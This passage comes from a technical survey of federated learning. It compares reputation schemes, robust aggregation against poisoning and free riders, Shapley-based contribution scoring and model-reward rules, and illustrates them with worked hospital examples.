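|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal shares | 91% | 93% | 96% | −0.31 | 0.83 |
| MNIST, unequal sizes | 88% | 92% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, unequal classes | 53% | 53% | 73% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, equal shares | 46% | 48% | 61% | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, unequal sizes | 43% | 47% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
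| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 31% | 32% | 35% | 0.79 | 1.00 |

RFFL achieves the high correlations it was designed for on unequal data, but its correlations on equal shares mean little. With equal shares of MNIST, the average and best standalone accuracies both round to 91%, and the average and best final accuracies both round to 96%, so the coefficient of 0.83 mostly reflects differences of about a percentage point. RFFL also did less well on one of the two text datasets, where its correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for averaging and 0.93 for the 2020 method by Lyu, Xu and Wang, which scores updates on a validation set.

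### Robustness against attackers and free riders

For the robustness tests, Xu and Lyu compared RFFL with four rules that replace the plain average. In the first, the server takes the median of the updates separately for each parameter. Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance to the nearest other updates and averages only the updates with the lowest scores. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each entry in an update, so the update's size has no effect. FoolsGold, a defence against one attacker posing as several participants, gives less weight to updates that closely resemble each other.

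Two attackers or free riders joined ten honest participants with equal shares of MNIST. The table shows the accuracy of the honest participants' models and, for label flipping, the accuracy of the best model.

| Method | Targeted: label flipping | Untargeted: re-scaling | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97% | 10% | 97% |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 10% | 57–64% |
| FoolsGold | 10% | 10% | 10–11% |
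| SignSGD | 9% | 50–66% | 9% |
| Median | 0.3% | 10–48% | 1% |
| RFFL | 93% | 92–94% | 91–94% |

RFFL was the only method that never failed. Its lead over plain averaging under re-scaling is credible, and the normalisation of updates may explain most of it. Free riders do little damage because their random noise averages out to about zero. RFFL withheld the model from them, but the honest participants' models were three to six points less accurate than under averaging.

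The comparison with the other rules is much weaker evidence, because some of them probably did not work as intended. The median scored 0.3% and 1%, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) reports 97% for the median on MNIST with three attackers among ten participants, although under a different attack. Xu and Lyu also describe Multi-Krum as excluding the updates furthest from the mean, which one huge update can drag towards itself. Using distances to the nearest neighbours avoids this problem. The plain average's results are also puzzling, since it reached 93% on MNIST without attackers and 97% with free riders.

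### Attackers that pass and honest participants that fail

RFFL did not identify all the label-flippers. A participant that mislabels one digit out of ten still labels the other nine correctly, so its update resembles the aggregate. Two such attackers did not harm even plain averaging, so missing them hardly mattered. With eleven attackers and ten honest participants, the model trained by plain averaging misclassified 49% of the 1s as 7s. Under RFFL, the honest participants' models made no such errors and reached up to 93.5% accuracy.

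Xu and Lyu found that when attackers are numerous, the server can mistake honest participants for attackers and remove them. The removed participants then train alone, safe from the attack but without any benefit from collaboration. Their accuracy of 93.5% is not far above the 91% of standalone training. Xu and Lyu also tested five honest participants with two, five or ten label-flippers, using equal and unequal data sizes. In almost all of the six cases, only attackers remained. Attackers outnumbered honest participants in just two of the cases, so this failure does not require a majority of attackers. Reputation is also self-reinforcing, because a participant that gains reputation gains weight in the aggregate, which then resembles its updates more closely.

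RFFL's other weakness is that free riders can disguise their updates as honest ones. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how good a model free riders could obtain from a group of ten. Under RFFL, those that sent plain noise ended up with about 11% accuracy on MNIST, while those that disguised their updates got up to 88%.

Free riders may also start out honest and stop training later, for example because an organisation's budget changes. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, lists RFFL among the methods that cannot detect this, and notes that such methods often rely on behaviour in earlier rounds. The arithmetic above suggests that RFFL's memory is not the main problem, because the server would remove one of the ten honest participants within four or five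 rounds if it began to send noise. However, its reputation might never fall if it sent good imitations of honest updates.

Nakamura's own detector judges each round separately. Participants also report how often each weight in one layer changed noticeably during local training, and the server compares these records with each other and with the pattern it would expect from an imitator. In tests with ten participants, one of which stopped training after two rounds, the detector averaged an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most free riders and rarely accuses honest participants. The weakest result, 0.86, came from a single run in which an honest participant's record happened to resemble an imitation.

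### Filters and softer penalties since 2021

Newer tests confirm that no simple rule works against every kind of attack. Al-Masri trained models on CIFAR-10 with ten participants whose data differed. Three of the participants were attackers.

| Rule | Small, hidden distortions | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| Median | 49% | 47% | 71% |
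| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 59% | 47% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| FedTether | 69% | 60% | 72% |

Multi-Krum was among the best rules against large noise, even though it failed against re-scaling in Xu and Lyu's tests. Plain averaging beat both Multi-Krum and the median against hidden distortions, because those two rules discarded honest updates that were merely unusual. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, also finds that robust rules can become much less accurate when participants' data are very different. FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, measures each update's distance from the median and reduces the weight of clear outliers only, so it is identical to federated averaging when there are none. The attackers in these tests did not coordinate or adapt to the defence.

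Accuracy also may not show how many honest participants a filter rejects. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, counted these rejections in groups of 14 honest participants and 6 attackers. A reputation scheme based on cosine similarity, with the median as its cut-off, caught nearly all attackers but also flagged 29–47% of honest participants. Multi-Krum, set to keep 13 of 20 updates, rejects seven in every round, so it flags 35% of honest participants when there are no attackers.

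Bouchiha and Blanc instead average each update with its nearest neighbours before filtering, and base each participant's reputation on how often it passes the filter. Their scheme wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 26% of honest participants. The higher rates came mostly from tests where the attack was active for only part of the training.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) treats suspicious participants less drastically. It combines three scores, which measure whether an update fits the participant's own past updates, whether it is an outlier among the current ones, and whether the participant takes part regularly. Reputation starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. The server reduces the weight of participants with middling reputations and excludes only those below half the threshold. Excluded participants can recover, unlike in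 RFFL.

With 100 participants on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.1% as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 30%. Without the gradual reduction of weights, accuracy with 30% attackers was only 76.7%, the largest drop from removing any component. A stealthy attack by colluding participants still raised the model's loss from 1.5 to 3.8.

### MURIM: checking speed and privacy as well

*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), a reputation-based payment scheme, also checks what participants report about themselves. Participants tell the server how much computing power they have and add random noise to their updates to protect their data. A participant might exaggerate its computing power, or add more noise than agreed, which makes its update less useful. The server runs two checks in each round.

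- **Computing power.** The server calculates how long training should take with the reported resources and compares this with the actual time. A match scores 1, a small deviation 0.5 and a larger one 0.
- **Privacy noise.** The server cannot observe the noise directly, so it computes a contribution score from the size of the update and its cosine similarity to the aggregate. A score in the normal range for the group counts as 1, a borderline score as 0.5 and an outlier as 0.

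A participant's reliability in a round is the product of its scores on the two checks, and the server collects this evidence over many rounds. A participant that passes the first check and is borderline on the second has a reliability of 0.5 for that round. The server excludes participants whose reliability is below a threshold and pays the rest according to their contribution, speed and reliability. A participant with slow computers is therefore paid less, even if it reports them honestly.

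When averaging, MURIM gives more weight to updates whose directions few others share, so that large clusters of similar participants do not dominate. This fits poorly with the rest of the design. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, gains influence on the model, but its low similarity to the aggregate reduces its contribution score and may make it look like an outlier.

In tests with 90 honest participants and 10 dishonest ones, the server removed all the dishonest participants and none of the honest ones when everyone held similar data. When their data differed, the result depended on the threshold. The table shows average counts over several runs on the ADULT dataset, where the task is to predict from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000.

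| Reliability threshold | Honest participants removed (of 90) | Dishonest participants remaining (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 49% |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 59% |

No threshold removed all the dishonest participants and kept all the honest ones. The best threshold varied between datasets, and a real server could not identify it, because it does not know which participants are dishonest. Accuracy was close to chance at most thresholds, so it is hard to judge how the removals affected the model.

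Madabushi and colleagues report that MURIM is up to 85% more robust against poisoning. It lost 0.87 percentage points of accuracy, while a version of federated averaging with privacy noise lost 5.92. Plain averaging lost only 1.29 points, so the attack was mild and MURIM's advantage small. They also describe MURIM as truthful, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that honesty is a participant's best strategy or that the scheme withstands collusion. Dorner and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy under their own penalties, but with much narrower assumptions.

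### Reputation and secure aggregation

All these schemes require the server to see each participant's update, which can reveal information about the participant's data. Many projects therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that exposing individual updates is often illegal in regulated fields. MURIM and FLARE offer partial protection by having participants add noise, but the server still receives a separate update from each of them. Under secure aggregation, the server could not calculate the cosine similarities that RFFL needs, so hospitals that must hide their updates cannot use RFFL in its present form.

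Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also doubt that cosine similarity measures contribution well, even when the server can compute it. The measure ignores the size of updates, and two models that look closely aligned can behave very differently. Comparing updates with the aggregate is also unreliable, because the aggregate may already contain the bad updates that the server needs to detect.

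## Measuring what each participant contributes

Reputation schemes such as RFFL score a participant by how closely its update resembles the group's. But to match rewards to contributions, the server needs to know how much that participant's involvement improves the model. Researchers calculate this from coalition values. The coalition value v(S) is the quality, such as test accuracy, of the model that a subset S of the participants could train together.

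### Four measures at three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals, not the ones in the earlier example, train a model to detect a disease. Guessing would be right half the time, and a coalition's value is how many percentage points more accurate its model is than guessing. The figures are invented.

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 22 | 32 |

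A model trained on hospital A's data alone reaches 70% accuracy, and one trained on data from all three hospitals reaches 82%. A and B see similar patients, so adding B's data to A's raises accuracy by only 4 points. C has few scans, but they show types of patients that the others rarely see. Adding them raises accuracy by 6 points over A or B alone and by 8 points over A and B together.

The simplest measure is data size. If hospitals A, B and C hold 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000 scans, C gets a tenth of the credit. *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) considers this reasonable when all participants' data come from the same distribution, which is rare in practice. The server also has to trust the reported numbers, and a participant can raise its own count by copying records.

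Standalone accuracy gives the hospitals 20, 16 and 4, but it doesn't account for what the others already have. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with synthetic data in which one participant had 400 data points, another had 300 different ones, and a third had 250 copied from the first. Valued alone, the third participant's data scored slightly higher than the second's (0.135 against 0.131), although they added nothing new to the group.

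Leave-one-out measures a participant's contribution as the loss in quality when that participant leaves the full group. It gives A 32 − 22 = 10, B 32 − 26 = 6 and C 32 − 24 = 8. C now ranks ahead of B because A can largely replace B, while nobody can replace C. Leave-one-out undervalues participants whose data overlap. If two hospitals held identical, excellent data, the group could lose either one without harm, so both would score zero.

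The Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions over all joining orders, gives A 15, B 11 and C 6, so C is last again. In the synthetic experiment, the participant with 300 new data points had a higher Shapley value than the one with copies (0.049 against 0.042).

### The Shapley formula and semivalues

For N participants, the Shapley value of participant i is

φᵢ = (1/N) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / binom(N−1, |S|)

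The sum runs over all subsets S of the other participants, including the empty one, and binom(N−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. So the formula averages i's contribution over the subsets of each size, then averages the results across sizes.

| Hospital | Joining nobody | Joining one other | Joining both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | (8 + 22)/2 = 15 | 10 | 15 |
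| B | 16 | (4 + 18)/2 = 11 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 4 | (6 + 6)/2 = 6 | 8 | 6 |

The first column is standalone accuracy and the third is leave-one-out. C ranks last in the first column and overtakes B only in the third, when it joins last, because it is the only hospital whose contribution grows with the size of the group.

A semivalue averages how much a participant adds to coalitions of each size, then combines those averages using fixed, nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Standalone accuracy counts only what the participant achieves alone, leave-one-out counts only what it adds to the coalition of all the others, and the Shapley value weights every coalition size equally. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding how much each size should count, which is not a purely technical decision.

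### Fairness conditions

Sim and colleagues require a fair score to meet four conditions, and the Shapley value also meets a fifth.

- Uselessness: a participant that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Symmetry: two participants that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores.
- Monotonicity: if a participant's contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows, its score does not fall.
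- Strict monotonicity: if its contribution to at least one coalition grows and none shrinks, its score rises.
- Full distribution of the total: the scores add up to the value of the whole group.

All semivalues meet the first three conditions, and those that give every coalition size some weight also meet the fourth. Suppose C improves its scans so that A and C together reach 28 instead of 26, while all other coalition values stay the same. C's Shapley value rises from 6 to 6.33. Its standalone value and leave-one-out score do not change, so under those measures C would get no credit for it.

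Full distribution matters most when the reward is money. If each point of accuracy is worth €1,000, the shared model is worth €32,000. Paying by standalone accuracy would cost €40,000, and paying by leave-one-out would leave €8,000 undistributed, while Shapley payments would total €32,000.

These conditions guarantee only that the scores follow from the coalition values. If the test set contains few of C's patients, the values of coalitions that include C are too low, and so is C's Shapley value. This is one reason scores can be biased against institutions with rare data.

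### Ratios instead of differences

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, replace the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) with the relative improvement

v(S ∪ {i}) / v(S) − 1

and again average over all orders. If S has no value, as when i joins first, the improvement counts as zero. They argue that raising a weak model from 10% to 20% accuracy can matter more than raising a strong one from 90% to 92%. However, the ordinary Shapley value already gives the first improvement five times as much credit.

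The score provably meets adapted versions of the fairness conditions for model rewards, so those conditions do not determine a unique measure. The ratio-based scores do not add up to the total, but this matters less when the reward is a model, which the server can copy freely.

In the hospital example, the ratio-based score puts the smaller participant C at a disadvantage, although Filter and colleagues expect it to help smaller participants. The scores are 1.15 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.22 for C, so C gets 19% of A's score instead of 40%. A raises the value from 4 to 26 when it joins C, an improvement of 550%. C can never improve a coalition by more than 37.5%, and the score no longer includes what C can do alone.

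Filter and colleagues also simulated seven participants, where participant k has k units of data and a coalition's value is the square root of its total data. They report that the weaker participants did better than under the ordinary Shapley value. But the published formula gives the weakest participant about 13% of the strongest participant's score, compared with about 22% under the ordinary Shapley value. The ratio-based score is therefore a poor choice for a consortium that wants to protect its small members.

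### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation requires training a model for every possible coalition of the N participants, or 2^N − 1 trainings. Three participants need 7 trainings and six need 63. If one training takes an hour, ten participants need 1,023 hours, or about 43 days, and twenty need about 120 years. Leave-one-out needs only N + 1 trainings.

The server can reduce the computation mainly by not training a model for each coalition or by considering fewer coalitions. Some newer methods don't use coalitions and instead score each update directly.

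### Rebuilding coalition models from one training run

The most common shortcut reuses the updates that participants send anyway.

1. The participants train the shared model once, and the server stores every update.
2. To imitate a coalition such as A and C, the server takes the model from the start of a round and applies only the updates from A and C.
3. It measures the quality of the rebuilt model on the test set and uses the result as the coalition value.
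4. It does the same for all other coalitions and puts the values into the Shapley formula.

The server can score participants by rebuilding the models that different groups of them would have trained. It can do this once for the whole run, by adding up each participant's updates over all rounds, or separately in every round, combining the round scores at the end. Chen and colleagues left the once-only version out of their experiments because its errors accumulate. For example, when the server rebuilds the model that participants A and C would have trained without B, it uses A's update from round 50, which A computed from a model that B had helped to shape. A and C alone would have reached a different model by then. Scoring each round separately limits the error because every rebuilt model starts from the actual shared model.

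Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the round-by-round version with true Shapley values, computed by training every coalition from scratch, for nine participants on four image datasets. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely, ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

The server still has to test 2^N − 1 models, or 511 per round for nine participants, though *Scalable Data Point Valuation in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that testing usually takes far less computing and communication than training. The same paper says that researchers typically measure the error in approximate scores by their cosine similarity to the true scores. This test is lenient, since leave-one-out and the Shapley value have a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the hospital example even though they rank B and C differently.

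The scores also depend on how the server combines updates. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) compared popular aggregation strategies and found that most produced similarly accurate models but different round-based Shapley scores. A participant with a disappointing score could reasonably blame the choice of strategy and leave the federation.

### Adding up small classifiers

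*Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* (Pandl, Leiser and colleagues, 2022) describes SaFE, a faster way to test coalitions, designed for hospitals.

1. All the hospitals train the shared neural network in the usual way.
2. Each hospital runs its own scans through the finished network and records the activations in a layer near the output. These numbers, called deep features, summarise each scan.
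3. Each hospital trains a logistic regression, a small and simple classifier, on its deep features and sends it to the server.
4. The server runs each small classifier once on the deep features of the test set and stores the outputs.
5. For any coalition, it adds up the stored outputs of the members and checks how accurate the combined predictions are.

With ten hospitals, the server runs ten small classifiers, and evaluating each of the 1,023 coalitions then takes only a few additions per test scan. The number of coalitions still grows exponentially with the number of hospitals, but each one takes so little computation that this hardly matters for a typical medical consortium.

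The method may underestimate C's contribution because all the hospitals, including C, trained the network that produces the features. A coalition without C still benefits from whatever the network learned from C's data.

### Sampling orders at random

The server can also save work by considering only some of the possible joining orders. It draws an order at random, adds the participants one by one, records how much the value rises each time, and averages over the orders it has drawn.

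With few samples, the result depends heavily on luck, since early participants usually gain the most. Suppose the server draws the orders A-B-C and B-A-C. C comes last both times and gets a score of 8 instead of 6. Structured sampling corrects for this by placing each participant in every position equally often. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do this and give C exactly 6, but A gets 17.3 and B 8.7. The other three orders are also balanced, but they give A 12.7 and B 13.3, which puts B ahead of A. The scores still vary because a participant's gain depends on who joined before it as well as on its position.

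The server can save more computation by truncation, which means stopping partway through an order once the remaining participants could add almost nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, combine truncation with models rebuilt from updates and skip whole rounds in which the shared model barely improved. They report that their method closely approximates the true Shapley values with much less computation than earlier methods, especially when participants' data differ.

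### Scoring each class separately

Other methods don't need a test set. The cosine gradient Shapley value scores a participant by the cosine similarity between its whole update and the aggregate, much as RFFL does. Tastan, Fares and colleagues (2024), in *Redefining Contributions*, found that this works poorly for large networks and developed ShapFed, which uses only the last layer. That layer has one column of weights for each class the model can predict. For each class, the server computes the cosine similarity between the participant's column and the same column of the aggregate, then averages these similarities to get the participant's overall score. For ten participants, this takes 11 evaluations instead of 1,023.

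Tastan and colleagues tested ShapFed on chest X-rays divided equally among five participants. The first participant had 40% of one class and none of the other, the fifth had the reverse, and the third had an even mix. True Shapley values were highest for the third participant and lowest for the first and fifth, and ShapFed's scores showed the same pattern. The whole-update method gave the fourth participant a disproportionately high score. ShapFed's result is encouraging, but the researchers compared the scores visually, in heatmaps, and did not report a numerical error.

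Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, propose CELM, which estimates contributions from logits instead of comparing updates with the aggregate. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. The idea is that a model trained on many examples of a class can produce a high logit for that class.

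1. For each participant's model and each class, the server starts with an image of random noise.
2. It adjusts the pixels over 200 steps to make the logit for that class as high as possible, with a small penalty on extreme pixel values.
3. From the final logit, it subtracts the average logit that the previous shared model reaches in the same procedure. It sets negative results to zero and treats the rest as evidence that the participant knows the class.
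4. For each class, it calculates each participant's share of the total evidence.
5. A participant's score is its average share over all classes.

Suppose the evidence for a common disease is 8, 6 and 1 for hospitals A, B and C, and the evidence for a rare disease is 1, 0 and 4. C has 7% of the evidence for the common disease and 80% for the rare one. CELM averages these shares with equal weight, however few patients have each disease, so C scores 0.43, ahead of A at 0.37 and B at 0.20. The equal weighting deliberately favours rare data, and it means that CELM does not approximate a Shapley value based on overall accuracy.

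CELM computes scores only in the first 5% of rounds, while each participant keeps its own last layer. After that, the shared model can recognize all the classes and the differences between participants fade. With five participants and ten classes, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, scoring takes 120,000 single-image passes through the network, slightly more than two passes over the training set. The amount of computation grows with the number of participants, classes and rounds, but not exponentially.

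Ukaye and colleagues used the scores as weights when averaging updates. On skin lesion images from six centres, the resulting model had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 70%, compared with 62% for ShapFed and 61% for equal weights. CELM also separated free riders from honest participants almost perfectly in four test settings. In one of these settings, where another participant held rare classes, the whole-update method usually scored the free rider above honest participants.

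These tests show that the scores are useful for training, but not that it would be safe to base payments on them. Ukaye and colleagues exclude participants that try to corrupt the process and acknowledge that badly calibrated models can distort the scores. Because scores are frozen early, a participant could train honestly for the first ten of 200 rounds, then stop and keep its score.

### Scoring updates that the server cannot see

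All the shortcuts above require an individual update or classifier from each participant. Ukaye and colleagues could estimate from the models how common each skin disease was at each centre, with about half the error of assuming equal numbers of each disease. Secure aggregation prevents such estimates, but it also prevents the server from rebuilding coalition models.

One solution is to keep the full Shapley calculation and encrypt the models. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) does this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but testing even one model this way takes a lot of computation. Another solution is quality inference, which uses the random choice of participants in each round. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) found it less accurate than leave-one-out, especially in larger groups.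 In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025) combine quality inference with a method that detects misbehaviour by testing groups of participants. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object that group tests reveal more than secure aggregation should, and that quality inference does not suit consortia in which every institution takes part in every round.

The Fair-Private score uses what each participant can work out for itself. A participant knows its own update and the shared model before and after the round, so it can build the model with only its own update and the model with every update except its own. These two models give its standalone value and its leave-one-out score, the first and last columns of the Shapley table. The Fair-Private score averages the two and rescales the results so that they add up to the total. In the hospital example it gives 15, 11 and 6, which exactly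 match the Shapley values, but only because each hospital's middle column happens to be the average of the outer two.

With nine participants, the match was less exact. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the true Shapley values.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain MRI | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue images | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
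| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

In a separate comparison, the cosine similarity between a participant's model and the aggregate correlated with the round-by-round approximation at only 0.00 to 0.21. Fair-Private became less accurate as groups grew. On skin lesion data, its correlation with the round-by-round scores fell from 0.94 with six participants to 0.87 with fifteen.

Fair-Private's main weakness is that participants calculate their own scores and could exaggerate them. The Everybody-Else score prevents this by scoring participant i using only the other participants' reports. Each reports how much better the full group does than the reporter does alone, and how much value the group has without the reporter. Participant i belongs to both groups, so averaging these reports gives an indirect estimate of i's contribution.

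Everybody-Else ranks participants in nearly the same order as Fair-Private but gives them much more similar scores. In the hospital example, the scores are 11.75 for A, 10.75 for B and 9.5 for C. The effect is stronger in larger groups. If the Fair-Private averages of nine participants add up to the total, a participant that contributes nothing still receives 98% of an equal share. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that Everybody-Else violates the uselessness condition, but they consider this a minor drawback given its resistance to manipulation. The violation matters little for ranking participants but a lot for paying them. The researchers subtract the lowest score and rescale before measuring errors, and a consortium would have to do something similar before paying anyone.

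Participants can still lower each other's scores. In a test with six participants, one accounted for up to 31% of another's score, so a false report could distort that score considerably. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest taking the median of the reports instead of the sum. Both scores also require every participant to have the test set, so dishonest participants could tailor their data to it.

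## How large each participant's reward should be

A contribution score ranks the participants, but the consortium still has to decide how good a model each should get. The server can copy a model, unlike money, so one participant's reward need not reduce another's. In the earlier example, the three hospitals have Shapley values of 15, 11 and 6, and their shared model is 32 points more accurate than guessing. If they had to divide the 32 points like money, they could not give both A and B at least as much as each can reach alone, which is 20 points for A and 16 for B, or 36 in total. The server can instead give all three the full 32 points. It can also give some of them a weaker model, but that would not make anyone else's more accurate.

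### The ρ-Shapley rule

Several later schemes build on a rule that Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*. Participant i receives a model of value

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ · v(N)

where φᵢ is its Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value in the group and v(N) is the value of the model that everyone trains together. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how strongly rewards depend on contributions. The hospitals would receive the following, in points above guessing.

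| ρ | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 32 | 23.5 | 12.8 | 68.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 17.2 | 5.1 | 54.3 |

At ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. Hospital C contributes 40% as much as A, so it gets 40% of A's reward, a model with 62.8% accuracy instead of the 54% it could reach alone. Lowering ρ to 0.5 raises C's reward by 58% and B's by 17%, while A gets the full model at every ρ.

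The rule is guaranteed to be fair for values of ρ above 0 and up to 1. At ρ = 0 it is not fair, because a participant that adds nothing gets the same model as everyone else. Sim and colleagues do not consider values above 1, which lower the total and are not needed for any other goal. The row for ρ = 2 is included only to show what can go wrong.

### Who would leave

The rule has to balance fairness against three other conditions.

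- Individual rationality: every participant gets a model at least as good as the one it could train alone.
- Stability: no subset of participants could leave, train together and all end up with better models.
- Group welfare: the rewards add up to as much as possible.

Fairness here includes the conditions of uselessness, symmetry, strict monotonicity and strict desirability. Strict desirability means that if one participant adds at least as much as another to every coalition, and more to at least one, it must receive a better model than the other.

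At ρ = 2, every hospital still does better than alone, but B and C would gain by leaving together, because their joint model would give each of them 22 points instead of the 17.2 and 5.1 they receive. At ρ = 1, C would still gain by leaving with B, since it receives only 12.8 points, but B receives 23.5 and would stay. By the paper's formulas, the three-hospital collaboration is stable up to ρ ≈ 1.21 and individually rational up to ρ ≈ 2.23.

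These limits change with the data, so an improvement by one member can break up the group unless the others revise the rule. In the earlier example, C improved its scans so that A and C together reached 28 points instead of 26. At ρ = 1, C's reward then rises from 12.8 to 13.2, but B's falls from 23.5 to 21.6, because A and C now need B less. B and C would both gain by leaving to train a model together, which would reach 22 points, so the group would have to lower ρ to about 0.95 to keep them.

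Proportional rewards can also leave a participant worse off than if it had trained alone. Sim and colleagues give an example with two participants whose data are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so at ρ = 1 the second receives 8 · 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it would have alone. Any ρ up to 0.92 gives it at least 5. The problem can arise when participants' data overlap, because a participant's Shapley value is then lower than the value of its data alone.

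Filter and colleagues use their ratio-based scores in the same formula. This variant also does not guarantee individual rationality at every ρ, and at ρ = 1 it would give hospital C a model worth only 6.2 points.

Sim and colleagues measure value by information gain, which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This avoids the need for a validation set, which participants may not agree on. For example, one hospital may care most about accuracy for women and another about accuracy for young patients. But more information does not always mean better predictions. In tests on diabetes and house-price data, the models participants received as rewards predicted worse than models trained on their own data alone in around 15% of cases. The scheme also relies on a trusted party that collects everyone's raw data, so federated learning needs other methods to deliver such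 rewards.

### Whether equal models drive strong participants away

At ρ = 0, the hospitals' rewards satisfy every condition except fairness. A could not get a better model by leaving, and neither could B and C. In this theory, equal rewards therefore do not drive strong participants away unless A cares how good its rivals' models are, contributing data is burdensome, or the shared model works less well for A's patients than A's own model.

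Only intense rivalry would make A stay out. Without A, B and C can still reach 22 points together. If A joins at ρ = 0, it gains 12 points and each rival gains 10, so A stays out only if a one-point gain for each rival hurts it more than 1.2 times as much as a one-point gain of its own helps it. Competing banks might come close to this, but hospitals in one network should not. At ρ = 1, B and C average 18.1 points, less than the 22 they would reach without A, so even a very hostile A would join.

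### When data cost money

Costs change what participants contribute, even if nobody leaves. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) assume that every participant can collect examples from the same distribution at a fixed cost per example, and that each weighs its model's accuracy against its costs. If everyone receives the same model unconditionally, no participant gains by leaving, but only the one with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects exactly as much as it would alone. The others benefit from that data for free, and collecting another example would cost them more than it is worth.

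For instance, a law might require makers of self-driving cars to share their data. Under these assumptions, each maker would then collect less data itself and end up with about as much in total as before.

The remedy is to tie a participant's accuracy to the data it shares. The server announces the following schedule in advance.

1. Up to the amount of data that a participant would collect alone, it receives a model trained only on its own data.
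2. Beyond that amount, each further example raises the accuracy of its model by slightly more than the example costs.
3. Once this schedule reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, the participant receives that model.

Suppose ten hospitals have nearly identical costs, and each values a gain of 1.25 points of accuracy as much as the cost of 1,000 labelled scans. Accuracy follows the paper's simplified formula, a − 2√(k/m), where m is the number of scans, a = 95% is the best possible accuracy and k = 10 is the difficulty of the task.

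| Arrangement | Scans per hospital | Accuracy | Cost per hospital, in points | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 4,000 | 85.0% | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| Same model for all, unconditionally | 4,000 from one, none from nine | 85.0% | 5.0 for one, 0 for nine | 80.0 for one, 85.0 for nine |
| Accuracy tied to data shared | 10,430 | 93.0% | 13.0 | 80.0 |
| Highest total benefit | 1,860 | 90.4% | 2.3 | 88.0 |

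Tying accuracy to data yields by far the best model, and every hospital receives it in full. The server threatens to give weaker models to hospitals that contribute less, but it never has to do so if everyone responds rationally. However, the hospitals are no better off than if they trained alone, because the schedule uses the entire benefit of collaboration to get more data from them. Karimireddy and colleagues defend this by arguing that the benefit goes to the people who use the model, who in this case would be the patients. The hospitals would prefer the last row, but none would keep collecting 1,860 scans if it received the model regardless.

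The threat also depends on the server carrying it out. Once the data have arrived, the server loses nothing by giving everyone the full model, so it will be tempted to relent, and participants who expect this have no reason to contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server follows its published rule and knows the accuracy formula, that all examples are equally useful, and that nobody submits fake data. An extension covers costs that the server does not know.

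### Paying the Shapley value in money

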